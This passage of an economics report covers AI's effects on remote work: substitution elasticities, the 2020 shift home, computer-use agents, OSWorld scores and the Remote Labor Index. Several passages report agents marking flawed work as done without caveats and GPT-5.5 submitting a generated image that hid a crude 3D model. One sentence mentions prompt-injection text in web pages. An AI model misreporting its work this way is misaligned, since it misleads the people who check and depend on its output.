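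Results for other elasticities show how much depends on this one number. The table gives output as a multiple of its starting level, with nobody moving to other work:

| Elasticity | Twice the remote labor | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 4.8 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 16 | 130 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 3.8 | 31 | 300 |

While AI has only doubled the supply of remote labor, the elasticity hardly matters, so economists could learn little from early growth figures about which row they were in. At 100 times the supply, the elasticity determines whether the economy gets a strong boost or becomes unlike any in history. The choice of a matters too, though less. Since a is remote work's share of the value produced, Dingel and Neiman's 46 percent of wages may be a better choice than a count of tasks. It would raise the ceiling in the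 cautious case from 1.52 to 1.85.

The Penn Wharton Budget Model projects that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035. It assumes that firms will at first find it worthwhile to automate only 23 percent of exposed tasks, that they will save about a quarter of the labor cost on those tasks, and that adoption will follow the pattern of earlier technologies such as cloud computing. Epoch considers what would happen if AI were abundant and did all remote work. Both forecasts could be right, since Penn Wharton's covers tools that help people and Epoch's covers what might come later.

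Epoch considers an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 unrealistically low because it comes from studies of food and other goods, and food is unusually hard to replace. Epoch prefers a value well above 1, and uses 10 for the optimistic case, partly because US output fell by only about 9 percent in early 2020 while roughly a third of workers went remote. It also cites a review of 682 estimates of how easily skilled and unskilled workers replace each other. Most fell between 1 and 3, and correcting for journals' preference for low results suggested a value near 4. On this view, a tenfold larger economy is probable, and reaching it in a decade would take growth of more than 25 percent a year.

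Critics respond that skill is a rough proxy for remoteness, since surgeons are highly skilled and can't work from home, while many call center workers can. They add that those estimates come from modest changes in the mix of workers, and nobody has seen one kind of labor multiply a hundredfold. The formula also assumes a constant elasticity, but online advice might replace many office visits without replacing physical work such as roof repair. Dingel and Neiman themselves warned, in a column for the research network CEPR, that jobs people can do at home and jobs they can't probably complement each other in important ways.

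Robots could loosen this limit by doing the physical work, but they face the equipment costs that software agents avoid. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can already perform three-quarters of physical tasks in the US, mostly in limited settings, but can compete with people on cost for only 0.3 percent of all job tasks. If prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10 percent.

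Bottlenecks can also appear within remote work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) reports that by August, interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Output per person rose, but human attention came to limit what the agents could achieve. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Epoch's scenario assumes that AI does all remote work, including this checking, so this bottleneck limits the scenario only while people still have to read what agents write.

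## What the 2020 move to remote work shows

In spring 2020, tens of millions of Americans moved their office jobs home within weeks and kept working online. People who expect AI agents to spread quickly can cite this as evidence that firms don't need decades to change how they do computer work. But some of what made that move so fast is missing for agents.

### Slow growth, then a jump

Before the pandemic, remote work spread about as slowly as earlier workplace technologies had. *Work from home, AI, and the labor market* (Davis, 2024) puts full days worked from home at 0.6 percent of paid US workdays in 1975, 2.2 percent in 1995 and 7.2 percent in 2019. In May 2020 the share reached 61.5 percent. It fell as offices reopened and had settled at about 28 percent by 2023, according to *The Evolution of Work from Home* (Barrero, Bloom and Davis, 2023). At the growth rate of 1975 to 2019, the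 rise from 7 to 28 percent would have taken about 24 years.

The peak is somewhat misleading. It is far above the 37 percent of jobs that Dingel and Neiman estimated people could do at home, probably in part because millions of in-person workers had lost their jobs and so had no paid workdays to count. The size of the later plateau depends on the survey. For September 2024, the Council of Economic Advisers, in *How Remote Work is Reshaping the Economy* (2025), reports that remote work made up 27.7 percent of workdays in the survey that Barrero and colleagues run, but only 16.4 percent of working hours in the government's monthly survey, and can't account for the difference. In both surveys, remote work is much more common than in 2019.

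Job advertisements changed more slowly. In *Remote Work Across Jobs, Companies and Space*, Hansen, Lambert and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to read nearly 600 million ads from five English-speaking countries and pick out those offering at least one remote day a week. In the US, the share of such ads rose from about 3.5 percent in 2019 to between 9 and 10 percent in mid-2026. In the UK, it rose from about 2 percent to nearly 17 percent. Across the five countries, the share roughly doubled between February and April 2020, then in most of them kept climbing until 2023, even as many people who had been working at home went back to the office. An ad commits an employer to an arrangement for months or years, and firms that could send everyone home in a few weeks took about three more years to decide what to promise new employees.

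Employers in the same industry also made very different choices about remote work. In 2022, Boeing and Lockheed Martin both offered it in roughly half of their ads for managers. By 2025, Lockheed Martin offered it in nearly all of them and Boeing in about a tenth. Among more than 31,000 US employers, Hansen and colleagues found that 91 percent of the variation in remote offers was between firms in the same broad industry. Some employers allow remote work without advertising it, so the actual differences may be smaller.

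Whether people could do a job at home was only a rough guide to whether firms offered remote work. In occupations that Dingel and Neiman had classified as suitable for it, an average of 16 percent of US job ads offered remote work in 2025, compared with 4 percent in other occupations. But the share among the suitable occupations ranged from almost zero to 59 percent. The suitable occupations included kindergarten teaching, but schools dropped video classes as soon as they could reopen. AI exposure scores have been a similarly rough guide to where people use AI.

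### Why it happened so fast

Four conditions made the jump possible:

1. Firms and households already had the tools. Zoom, Slack and Dropbox did not exist in 2000, when almost nobody had broadband at home. By 2018 more than 70 percent of American adults had it.
2. Lockdowns and fear of infection forced most offices to try remote work at the same time.
3. The same people kept doing the same jobs, so firms lost none of what their employees knew.
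4. Most workers liked it. They saved an average of 65 minutes on each day at home, mainly by not commuting, and on average would give up about 8 percent of their pay for the option of working at home two or three days a week.

The second condition helps explain why firms had not moved earlier, though they had the tools. Davis (2024), in *The Big Shift in Working Arrangements*, argues that when experiments are expensive, a firm may be right to stick with what it knows. A consulting firm could have sent its own staff home in 2019, but it could not have found out how the work would go with all its clients at home too. He contrasts this with a London Underground strike that made commuters try new routes. They kept some of these routes, which any commuter could have tried alone on any other day.

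During the forced trial of remote work, most American workers were pleasantly surprised by how much they got done at home, and employers planned more remote days for those who were most surprised. Countries with longer and stricter lockdowns also had more remote work afterward, which suggests that the experience changed people's minds.

### Whether the conditions hold for agents

Firms have most of the tools that agents need. Their files are online and their employees have logins, partly because of the move to remote work in 2020. By March 2024, 40 percent of US work meetings had at least one remote participant, so even people in the office now do much of their talking through software that an agent could join. Agents differ from video calls, which already worked well enough in 2020. A firm could tell in a day whether video calls worked, but it may take months to discover an agent's mistakes.

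Nothing forces firms to adopt agents at the same time. Competitive pressure builds gradually, and a firm can misjudge it for years. But agents also depend less on everyone moving together. A remote meeting needs all the participants to have the software, whereas a firm can have an agent check its invoices without any of its suppliers changing anything. Trials are also easy to run, since a manager can give an agent one task and stop if it goes badly. However, firms learn little from small trials about how they would run if agents did half the work, whereas in 2020 they learned how they ran with widespread remote work because they were forced to adopt it.

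The largest difference is that in 2020 the same people kept doing the work. An accountant who started working from home that March still knew which client paid late and whom to call about it, and her license and contract were still valid. An agent taking over her job would start without most of this. If she keeps the job and uses an agent herself, her knowledge stays in the firm. This may be one reason AI has so far spread faster as a tool for employees than as a replacement for them.

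Employees also have less reason to welcome agents than they had to welcome remote work, which gave most of them something they wanted. An agent that does the whole job mainly benefits the employer. Yalcinkaya and Bidwell (2026) point out that even people who willingly sign up for AI tools don't necessarily use them, and that distrust and fear of losing their jobs affect how much they use them.

Davis called remote work an exception to the usual slow pattern, and in July 2024 he predicted that AI would not cause large-scale job losses within ten years. One of his reasons has since weakened. He expected developers would often have to collect training data from scratch, but a firm can now give a general-purpose agent its existing documents. His point that unclear liability makes firms cautious still holds. Raffaella Sadun, who worked on the job-ad study, wrote in *How to put AI to work in your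 organization* (2026) that AI's effects were still very uneven across the economy, much as those of information technology were in the 1990s.

### What the fall in output showed

Epoch AI used the pandemic to estimate how easily remote work can replace in-person work. US output fell by about 9 percent between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. Epoch reasons that sending roughly a third of workers home would have reduced output much more if the two kinds of work were hard to substitute for each other. Some of the fall came from people who stopped working altogether, so the move itself may have barely reduced output. When Epoch fitted its production formula to US data, it got an elasticity of substitution of 12.9, but it warned readers to take that number with "a huge grain of salt".

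Another possible explanation Epoch gives is that people could have done many tasks remotely all along, and did them in the office only because they got slightly more done there. If so, the lockdowns changed where people did these tasks, but didn't test whether remote tasks can replace the ones that someone has to do on site.

The second explanation fits the events better. Accountants who worked from home kept doing accounts and did not take over from cooks or builders. Barrero and colleagues note that people in restaurants, construction and similar jobs mostly either went to their workplace or did not work. So 2020 provided few examples of one kind of work replacing the other.

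The effect on output would be large under either explanation, but its size would differ greatly. Epoch argues that the choice between them shouldn't matter much, because if more tasks are remote-capable, AI could take over more of them. Suppose that half of all work is remote-capable, instead of 34 percent, and that the elasticity is the cautious 0.5. Unlimited remote labor would then double output instead of raising it by half. A tenfold increase at that elasticity would require 90 percent of work to be remote-capable. If the second explanation is right, Epoch would need to support its case for a tenfold larger economy with its other evidence, such as the studies of skilled and unskilled labor.

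The 9 percent figure may also understate the damage. Doctors switched to video appointments, and Epoch acknowledges that official statistics may have missed a drop in the quality of care and other services. The figure also covers only a few months, and colleagues who already knew each other could work apart for a while before their firm noticed any harm to training or cooperation.

### Whether remote work prepared firms for AI

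Remote work could help prepare a firm to use AI. Managers of remote staff have to put instructions in writing, keep files online and judge people by what they produce, which would also help an AI agent do the work. Gregor Schubert, an economist at UCLA, tested this idea in *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2025), using US job ads up to September 2024. He could not observe which firms were using AI, so he counted ads that mentioned generative AI skills or tools.

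Comparing remote firms with others would not show cause and effect, because jobs that people can do at home also tend to be jobs that AI can help with. Schubert needed something that pushed firms toward remote work without otherwise affecting their interest in AI, so he used pressure from the local labor market. If two firms do similar work, the one hiring in a city with long commutes, or with many rival employers that could offer remote jobs, has more reason to let its staff work from home. He combined each of these pressures with how many of a firm's jobs people could do remotely to predict how remote the firm would become in 2021 and 2022, then checked whether the predicted differences corresponded to differences in later AI hiring. Economists call this the instrumental variable method.

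A remote share 10 percentage points higher raised the share of a firm's ads that mentioned generative AI in 2024 by about 0.6 percentage points. That is a big effect, since only 0.3 to 0.4 percent of all ads mentioned it. The effect held among firms in the same industry with similar exposure to AI and similar past hiring for technical skills. However, big cities have both long commutes and many AI specialists, so these controls may not have removed all the influence of location.

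Schubert found signs of two reasons for the effect. First, going remote seems to have prepared firms to use AI. Firms that went remote hired more people with skills in data management and machine learning, mostly for jobs that were not themselves remote, and firms with such skills adopted generative AI faster. Second, some firms may have turned to AI because remote work was going badly. The effect was weaker at firms with strong management and communication skills, and about twice as strong at firms that later ordered staff back to the office.

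His other main result is that after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the remote share of job ads at the tenth of firms whose jobs were most exposed to generative AI fell by 3.4 percentage points relative to a comparison group, or about 19 percent of its earlier level. The comparison group was a weighted mix of other firms whose remote hiring had followed the same path until the release. The exposed firms advertised fewer jobs of every kind, but remote jobs fell the most.

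UCLA Anderson Review's *Your Remote Job May Help AI Replace You* combines the two results. It describes firms that embraced remote work early as both adopting AI faster and relying less on new remote hires. The two groups of firms overlap, because the firms exposed to AI had been hiring remotely more than twice as much as the comparison group. But Schubert selected them for that exposure, not for going remote early.

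The evidence that AI reduced remote hiring is also weaker than the evidence that remote work sped up AI adoption. The gap opened in the same quarter that ChatGPT came out, and firms are very unlikely to have changed their hiring plans within a month of its release. Technology companies were also about to lay off many workers for reasons Schubert considers largely unrelated. He counted only fully remote jobs. Hansen and colleagues included jobs with as little as one remote day a week and found that the US share kept rising through 2023, so some employers may have switched from fully remote to hybrid jobs.

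Other researchers have also struggled to separate the effects of AI from those of remote work. HCL Review's *The Remote Work–AI Paradox* discusses a 2026 working paper by Lambert and Schindler on the decline in hiring of junior staff since late 2022, which many people blame on AI. When Lambert and Schindler considered both explanations together, an occupation's remoteness predicted the decline better than its exposure to AI did. Junior staff are harder to train and supervise from a distance, which may be why firms hired fewer of them.

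Remote work probably did prepare firms to use AI tools, but Schubert's data end before agents could take over many tasks, so they can't show that firms are ready to hand over whole jobs. Fully remote jobs, which 12 percent of full-time US employees held in 2023, are likely to be the best prepared. Barrero and colleagues say these include technical support, payroll processing, telephone sales and routine administration, and that most involve little teamwork and employers can easily check the results. Another 29 percent of employees split their week between home and the office. They typically go in from Tuesday to Thursday for meetings, training and mentoring, which their employers still want done in person even after experiencing remote work.

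## Agents that operate software through the screen

To do a remote employee's job, an agent has to work in the firm's email, spreadsheets and accounting system. One way is *computer use*, in which the agent operates ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. An agent that can read a screen and click as a person does should need no custom connection to these programs, because they already have interfaces for people. When OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, TechRadar concluded that businesses might no longer need custom connectors to automate parts of their work.

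### How the loop works

An agent works from a series of still pictures of the screen. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OSWorld*, describe the loop that most such agents follow. Suppose a small firm wants an agent to enter a supplier's invoice for $1,840 in a twenty-year-old accounting program:

1. The agent's software takes a screenshot, which shows the program's main menu, and sends it to the model along with the instructions and a record of earlier steps.
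2. The model interprets the picture and finds a button marked "Enter bills".
3. It chooses an action and writes it as a command, such as a click 300 pixels across and 540 down. The software then moves the mouse there and clicks.
4. The software takes a new screenshot.
5. The model checks whether the bill form has opened. If it has, the model goes on to the supplier's name, and if not, it tries something else.

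The loop repeats until the model marks the task as finished or impossible, or until it reaches a step limit.

Any of these steps can go wrong. The model might misread the total as $1,340, for example, and misreading is now the main problem in ordinary office programs. In Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), agents used only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes to do 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The best models scored 98 percent. Several lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving. Misreading caused 48 to 100 percent of the lost points for each of the seven models the company audited.

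Agents used to have much more trouble clicking in the right place. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) describes an agent that was supposed to make Bing a browser's default search engine. It correctly decided to click on the list of search engines, but kept clicking near the row of tabs instead. It gave up on this plan after 18 steps, which had taken 27 minutes and cost $8.47. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) scored more than 2,800 intermediate goals and found that newer models still make such mistakes in some programs.

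Timing can also cause errors. A reminder to install an update might appear after the agent takes a screenshot but before it clicks, so it presses the wrong button. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) found that web agents took many more steps on tasks they failed, mainly because they repeated actions or ran into unexpected pop-up windows. If the accounting program is slow to save and the agent presses the button again, the firm may pay the supplier twice.

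The agent may also fail to notice its own error. In tests by Artificial Analysis, 400 finished attempts lost points, and in 349 of them the agent reported the work as done without mentioning any limits. A bookkeeper therefore can't rely on the agent's reports to decide which invoices to check. Running the task again and comparing the results would catch only some errors, because for four of the models, 29 to 54 percent of the losses came from items the model got wrong on every attempt.

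### Scripts, connectors and screens

Firms automated work on the screen long before AI agents existed. In *robotic process automation* (RPA), a specialist records or writes a script for each procedure, such as copying a number from one program into a field in another. The script finds the field by its position, appearance or a label in the program's code. This works well for large volumes of identical work. But the script can't interpret what the fields mean, so if an update moves one, the script may stop or put the number in the wrong box. Firms with hundreds of scripts need people to keep repairing them. A computer-use agent looks at the screen afresh each time and can usually find a button that has moved.

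An agent can also bypass the screen. Many programs have an *application programming interface* (API), a set of commands that other software can send them. For example, an agent can send a command to create a bill with a given supplier and amount, and the program returns a confirmation or an error message. Developers used to write a separate connection for each pair of products. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 and other large AI companies later adopted, reduces this work. A software maker can build one connector that lists what its program can do, and any agent that supports the standard can use it. But someone still has to build and maintain the connector, and a twenty-year-old accounting program may have no API to connect to.

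| Route | Set-up cost | Speed | Common failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPA script | High, because a specialist has to script each procedure | Fast | The screen changes, or a case comes up that the script doesn't cover |
| API or standard connector | Low if a connector exists, high if the firm has to build one | Fast | The connector lacks a function, or its access expires |
| Computer use | Low, since the agent needs only an account and instructions | Slower, because the model has to interpret each new screen | The agent misreads a value, clicks in the wrong place or meets an unexpected window |

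Artificial Analysis measured how much using the screen adds to the cost by giving models the same office tasks but replacing the browser with tools for running code on the files. Like a connector, this bypasses the screen, though the two aren't quite the same. The top models scored 2 to 3 points higher with code. The cost of an attempt fell from $0.17 to $0.087 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, and from $2.90 to $0.94 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. On a set of longer banking tasks, code cut Terra's cost by about 80 percent.

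A firm can use these prices to estimate when a connector is worth building. Suppose the connector costs $20,000 and saves as much per invoice as code saved per office task. With Opus the saving is $1.96, so the connector pays for itself after about 10,000 invoices. With Terra the saving is about 8 cents, so it takes about 240,000. A firm that enters 300 invoices a month would recover the cost in nearly three years with Opus and in more than 60 with Terra. A bank with millions of transactions or a firm that needed fewer errors would still want the connector. But as models get cheaper, more firms can manage without one, which supports the case for fast diffusion.

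An agent can use a connector where one exists and the screen for everything else, so firms don't have to choose a single method. Models already mix methods when they can. In one set of tests from June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 put 78 percent of its effort into code, files and APIs, while Claude Opus 4.7 split its effort about equally between those methods and the screen.

### OSWorld and the human baseline

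The best-known test of computer use is OSWorld, which Xie and colleagues released in April 2024. It has 369 tasks, many of them taken from forums and tutorials, in software such as the Chrome browser, the Thunderbird email program and the LibreOffice office suite. One task is to delete Amazon's cookies from the browser. The agent works on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that researchers can reset after each attempt. A script then checks the final state of the files and settings, so the agent gets credit however it reached the result.

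Computer science students who had not seen the tasks before completed 72.36 percent of them. The best model at the time completed 12.24 percent, and no model completed more than 6.57 percent of the tasks that involved several programs.

Models passed the human score in early 2026. Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)* lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 72.5 percent, barely above the human score, and GPT-5.4, released in March, at 75 percent. By August, an agent from the Chinese company Intelligence Indeed had the top score, 90.2 percent, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*. Claude Fable 5, a general-purpose model working through the screen alone, scored 86.0 percent.

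The comparison with people is only approximate. The human score comes from the original test, while the models' scores come from OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version that the test's developer, XLANG Lab, made after other institutions reported about 300 faults. The students were also new to the tasks, so an experienced office worker would probably score well above them. According to Epoch AI, about 8 percent of the tasks are impossible by design, to test whether an agent will recognize this, and a near-perfect score would mean that a model can do simple, realistic tasks on a Linux computer. A typical task takes a person about two minutes.

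*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and collaborators, has 108 tasks that are much closer to a job and take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must submit an expense claim through an old reimbursement website. It must read the company's guide, work out the right amount from messy receipts, match them to emails and bank charges, and find missing employee details in an earlier report. A new email then changes what it should claim, and it can resolve one inconsistency only by asking the user.

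The test gives partial credit for each checkpoint an agent reaches, but counts a task as complete only if the agent reaches all of them, an average of 27 per task. The two scores differ greatly, as these results from *OSWorld 2.0* and from a list by Steel.dev, a company that tracks such benchmarks, show:

| Model | Partial credit | Tasks fully completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% |
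| Claude Opus 5, tested by Snorkel AI | 68.3% | 31.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3, tested by Meta | 66.9% | 32.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, tested by Anthropic with modified tasks and grading | 77.9% | 41.7% |

The highest recent score is 89.3 percent, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports for the offline tasks of a newer version, OSWorld 2.1. That score includes partial credit, so the share of tasks fully completed must be lower. Some of the apparent progress may also come from changes in the test, since GPT-6 Astra got 72.6 percent on the offline tasks of the August version and 79.5 percent on those of version 2.1.

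Still, even without the run that used modified tasks and grading, the best full-completion score rose from 20.6 to 32.0 percent within months. The failures in June had little to do with operating the screen, so a perfect connector to every program would not have prevented most of them. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that agents lost track of instructions, missed information that arrived partway through, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped checks. They spent less than 7 percent of their effort recovering from mistakes and repairing them. None of the models in that comparison completed a task longer than about two hours and 45 minutes.

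### Speed and wasted steps

Abhyankar and colleagues worked out the shortest sensible way to do each OSWorld task by hand and compared it with what 16 agents did. Even the highest-scoring agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary. A later version of the paper gives 2.7 to 4.3 times, but that figure is an agent's ordinary score divided by one that also penalizes steps wasted on failed tasks, rather than a simple count of extra steps. *UI-CUBE* (2025) found a similar range on business software tasks, where agents took 1.5 to 3.3 times as many steps as people on simple tasks and 1.2 to 2.1 times as many on complex ones.

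Each step was also slow. One agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which takes most people less than 30 seconds. Planning the next action and checking the last one took up 75 to 94 percent of the time. The agent sent the model its whole history at every step, so late steps could take three times as long as early ones.

Those agents date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones waste fewer steps. In *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests single screen elements such as menus and date pickers, agents typically needed no more steps than a person when they also received a list of the elements or a screenshot with each one numbered. But even the fastest combination of model and method took 3.7 times as long as a person.

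On long tasks, agents may now be faster than people. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model averages roughly 40 minutes per OSWorld 2.0 task, compared with 75 minutes for its predecessor and a human median of about 1.6 hours. The comparison favors the model, because its time comes from a simulation and it left many tasks incomplete. Speed also matters less when nobody is waiting. If an agent needs five minutes for an invoice that takes a clerk two, the firm can run the agent overnight or run several copies at once.

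### What computer use leaves in place

An agent that can use any program still needs permission to do so. If the firm gives the agent its own account, an administrator has to decide what it may see and change. If the agent uses an employee's account, the firm's records may not show whether the agent or the employee entered a payment, and the program may send a log-in code to the employee's phone. Vendors can add another step. For example, OpenAI turned Astra off by default for large business customers, so an administrator had to turn it on before employees could use it.

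The screen also doesn't show a firm's unwritten rules. The accounting program may accept any expense code for the $1,840 invoice, but the bookkeeper knows that this supplier's bills always go to one project and that the owner wants to see anything over $1,000. The agent could fill in every field with values the program accepts and still charge the wrong project or skip the owner's review. A connector would not supply these rules either.

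Web pages, emails and documents can also contain text written to make an agent follow an attacker's instructions, so firms have a reason to limit what the agent can open and do without approval.

Many websites try to keep automated visitors out. XLANG Lab found that search and shopping sites blocked its agents or showed them CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to tell people from machines. The group built its own versions of 31 web services for OSWorld 2.0, partly to avoid these blocks, so the scores don't reflect an obstacle that agents face on real sites. A firm can give an agent access to its own accounting program, but if a supplier's website blocks the agent, an employee will have to download the invoice.

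## How often agents finish real work to a professional standard

An agent that can use every program in an office may still produce work that nobody would pay for. To measure how often this happens, researchers have given agents jobs that people were once paid to do and asked human judges to compare the results. Agents do far better on some of these tests than on others, largely because the tests cover different kinds of work.

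### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index comes closest to testing digital labor directly. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organization, and Scale AI, a company that sells training data and tests to AI developers, released it in October 2025. It contains 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. One client wants a new 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone, and another wants a 60-second cartoon advertisement for a tree-care company, set to a recorded voice-over.

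Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected the projects for *Remote Labor Index* by recruiting 358 experienced freelancers from the website Upwork and buying samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. They added some projects from elsewhere. Each project includes a written brief, the files needed to do the work and the professional's finished version. The professionals had spent over 6,000 hours on the 240 projects, which were together worth more than $140,000. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some large ones raised the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

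Three people compare each agent's files with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's files as the commissioned work. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which the judges rate the AI's result at least as good as the professional's, so an agent gets no credit for a nearly finished project. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy the items on a list and still fall short of professional standards.

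The judges agreed with each other 94 percent of the time, but this is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because judges who rejected everything would have agreed even more often. The professional's version also counts as a success automatically, although a second freelancer given the same brief would presumably fall short sometimes, so an agent could be as good as the average freelancer and still score well below 100 percent.

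In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5 percent, or six projects worth $1,720 in total. That is less than half the average price of a single project. Across all agents, about 46 percent of submissions were of poor quality, 36 percent were incomplete and 18 percent contained corrupted files, with some overlap. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. In other submissions, a house looked different from one view to the next. The agents did best at making sound effects and logos, writing reports and programming interactive charts.

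### From 2.5 to 15.8 percent

By July 2026 the best score had risen to 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Early reports, such as one in the newsletter Import AI (2026), gave 16.1 percent, but the two figures differ by less than one project.

| Agent or model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
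| GPT-5.2 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5, new set-up | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, new set-up | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5, new set-up | 15.8% | 38 |

With only 240 projects, luck could move Fable 5's score by four or five percentage points in either direction, but it can't explain a rise from six projects to 38.

The rise came partly from better models and partly from the better equipment the researchers gave them. The July models ran in Claude Code and Codex, agent programs that programmers use, with an added tool for operating the screen. Each model had a desktop with more than 30 professional programs for tasks such as 3D modeling and video editing. It could work for up to 24 hours and use a powerful graphics chip when a project needed one. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5 because its fees are higher.

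The researchers also added a second agent as a critic, because agents tend to overrate their own work. The critic opened the finished files, compared them with the brief as a demanding client would, and listed the faults. The first agent then revised the files until the critic approved the work or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety reports that this improved the results, but doesn't say by how much.

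It is therefore unclear how much of the rise from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 came from the model. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 is better evidence of progress in the models, since both had much the same setup. A firm deciding whether to use agents may not care whether the gains came from the model or the agent software, because it can get improvements to both over the internet.

If every attempt by Fable 5 used its full $150 budget, each acceptable project would cost about $950, compared with an average of $633 for the professionals. The real cost was lower, because the researchers set the budget so that most projects would finish within it. But a client would also have to pay someone to work out which sixth of the results were good enough.

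The remaining failures were less crude than those of 2025. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier attempts, but up close, the prongs around the stone were carelessly rounded. Its floor plans were more accurate and its animations smoother, but the researchers judged that a client would still have rejected all three published examples. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since July, so the best agents of December 2026 would probably score higher.

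### Why an automated judge was too generous

Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace the judges with an AI agent that opened both sets of files and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers adjusted the agent's pass mark until it accepted about 3 percent of the work of four earlier models, which was about the share human judges had accepted. They then tested the agent on two models they had not used to set the pass mark.

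| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The automated judge overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold and Opus 4.8 more than twofold. The researchers say this is because a judge has to open a project in the right professional program, operate the program competently and look at the work as a client would, and agents still do these things badly. For example, one client wanted pictures of a redesigned bathroom based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture, but it had made the picture with an image generator. Its 3D model was crude and misshapen, which a judge would notice only by opening it.

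The pass mark may also have contributed to the problem. The researchers set it using work with many obvious faults, such as missing files, and newer models make fewer of these faults. The critic agent is also an AI, so it may overlook the same faults as the automated judge.

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, so it is useful for comparing models but much less useful to a firm that wants to know whether an agent's work is good enough to send to a client.

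### Longer projects were not harder

Agents fail more often on longer programming projects, as one might expect when there is more to get wrong. METR's time horizons depend on this pattern. But on the Remote Labor Index, the newest models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer.

The Center for AI Safety attributes this to the variety of the work. Transcribing a piece of music may not take a skilled person long, but agents can't yet do it well. A piece of digital art may take a person many hours and an agent a few minutes. When a test mixes such different projects, the time a person needs is a poor predictor of how hard the work is for an agent.

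Length could still matter within a field. A long animation could be harder for an agent than a short one, and the combined figures would hide it. Also, if the researchers divided the projects into five equal groups by length, Fable 5 would have only seven or eight successes in each, so they could easily miss a moderate decline in its success rate.

Still, the result is a reason not to use time horizons to forecast the automation of remote work in general. A model that can handle 27-hour programming tasks may fail at a one-hour job in another field. Agents may also be able to do some long jobs before they can do all the short ones. A firm would learn more by trying an agent on a few examples of its own work than by checking how long that work takes its employees.

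### Why GDPval scores are so much higher

AI models do far better on GDPval, a test OpenAI introduced in September 2025. Experienced professionals from 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other experts in the same occupation compare an AI's result with a professional's without knowing which is which. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, it reported that the experts had rated the model's work at least as good as the professional's in 70.9 percent of comparisons. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes this as parity with industry experts and adds that Claude Opus 4.6 probably did better. On the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.2 scored 2.5 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 4.2 percent.

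Project length is unlikely to account for much of the gap. Jobs in the Remote Labor Index take people more than twice as long on average as those in earlier tests, but agents did no worse on its longer projects than on its shorter ones. GDPval's instructions are not unusually clear by comparison either, since Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, find that the tasks in both tests are well defined and relatively self-contained.

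The kind of work is a better explanation. According to Mazeika and colleagues, the tasks on which GDPval found AI close to human level include writing, web search and administration. They built the Remote Labor Index to cover the rest of the freelance market as well, including much more design, audio and video. A model can reread a report and correct its mistakes, but to check a building design or a game, it has to open the result in another program and look at it or play it. Mazeika and colleagues traced many failures to agents' inability to do this. METR found, according to Epoch AI, that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer tasks than for the tasks behind METR's main figures.

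Neither score alone is a good guide to how fast agents could spread through offices. Most office workers spend far more time on documents and spreadsheets than on 3D models, so 15.8 percent is probably too low for their individual tasks. But GDPval's experts had already defined the task and supplied the material for it, and those steps are a large part of the work in many jobs. Brand and Burnham conclude that even high scores on such tests would not imply that AI could do whole digital professions.

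Epoch AI also argues that GDPval must be falling short as an early sign of automation, because models have matched the experts on it while AI's economic effects remain muted. The argument applies Patel's reasoning about revenue to a test and has the same weakness, since slow adoption would also keep the effects small.

### Epoch's tests on its own staff's work

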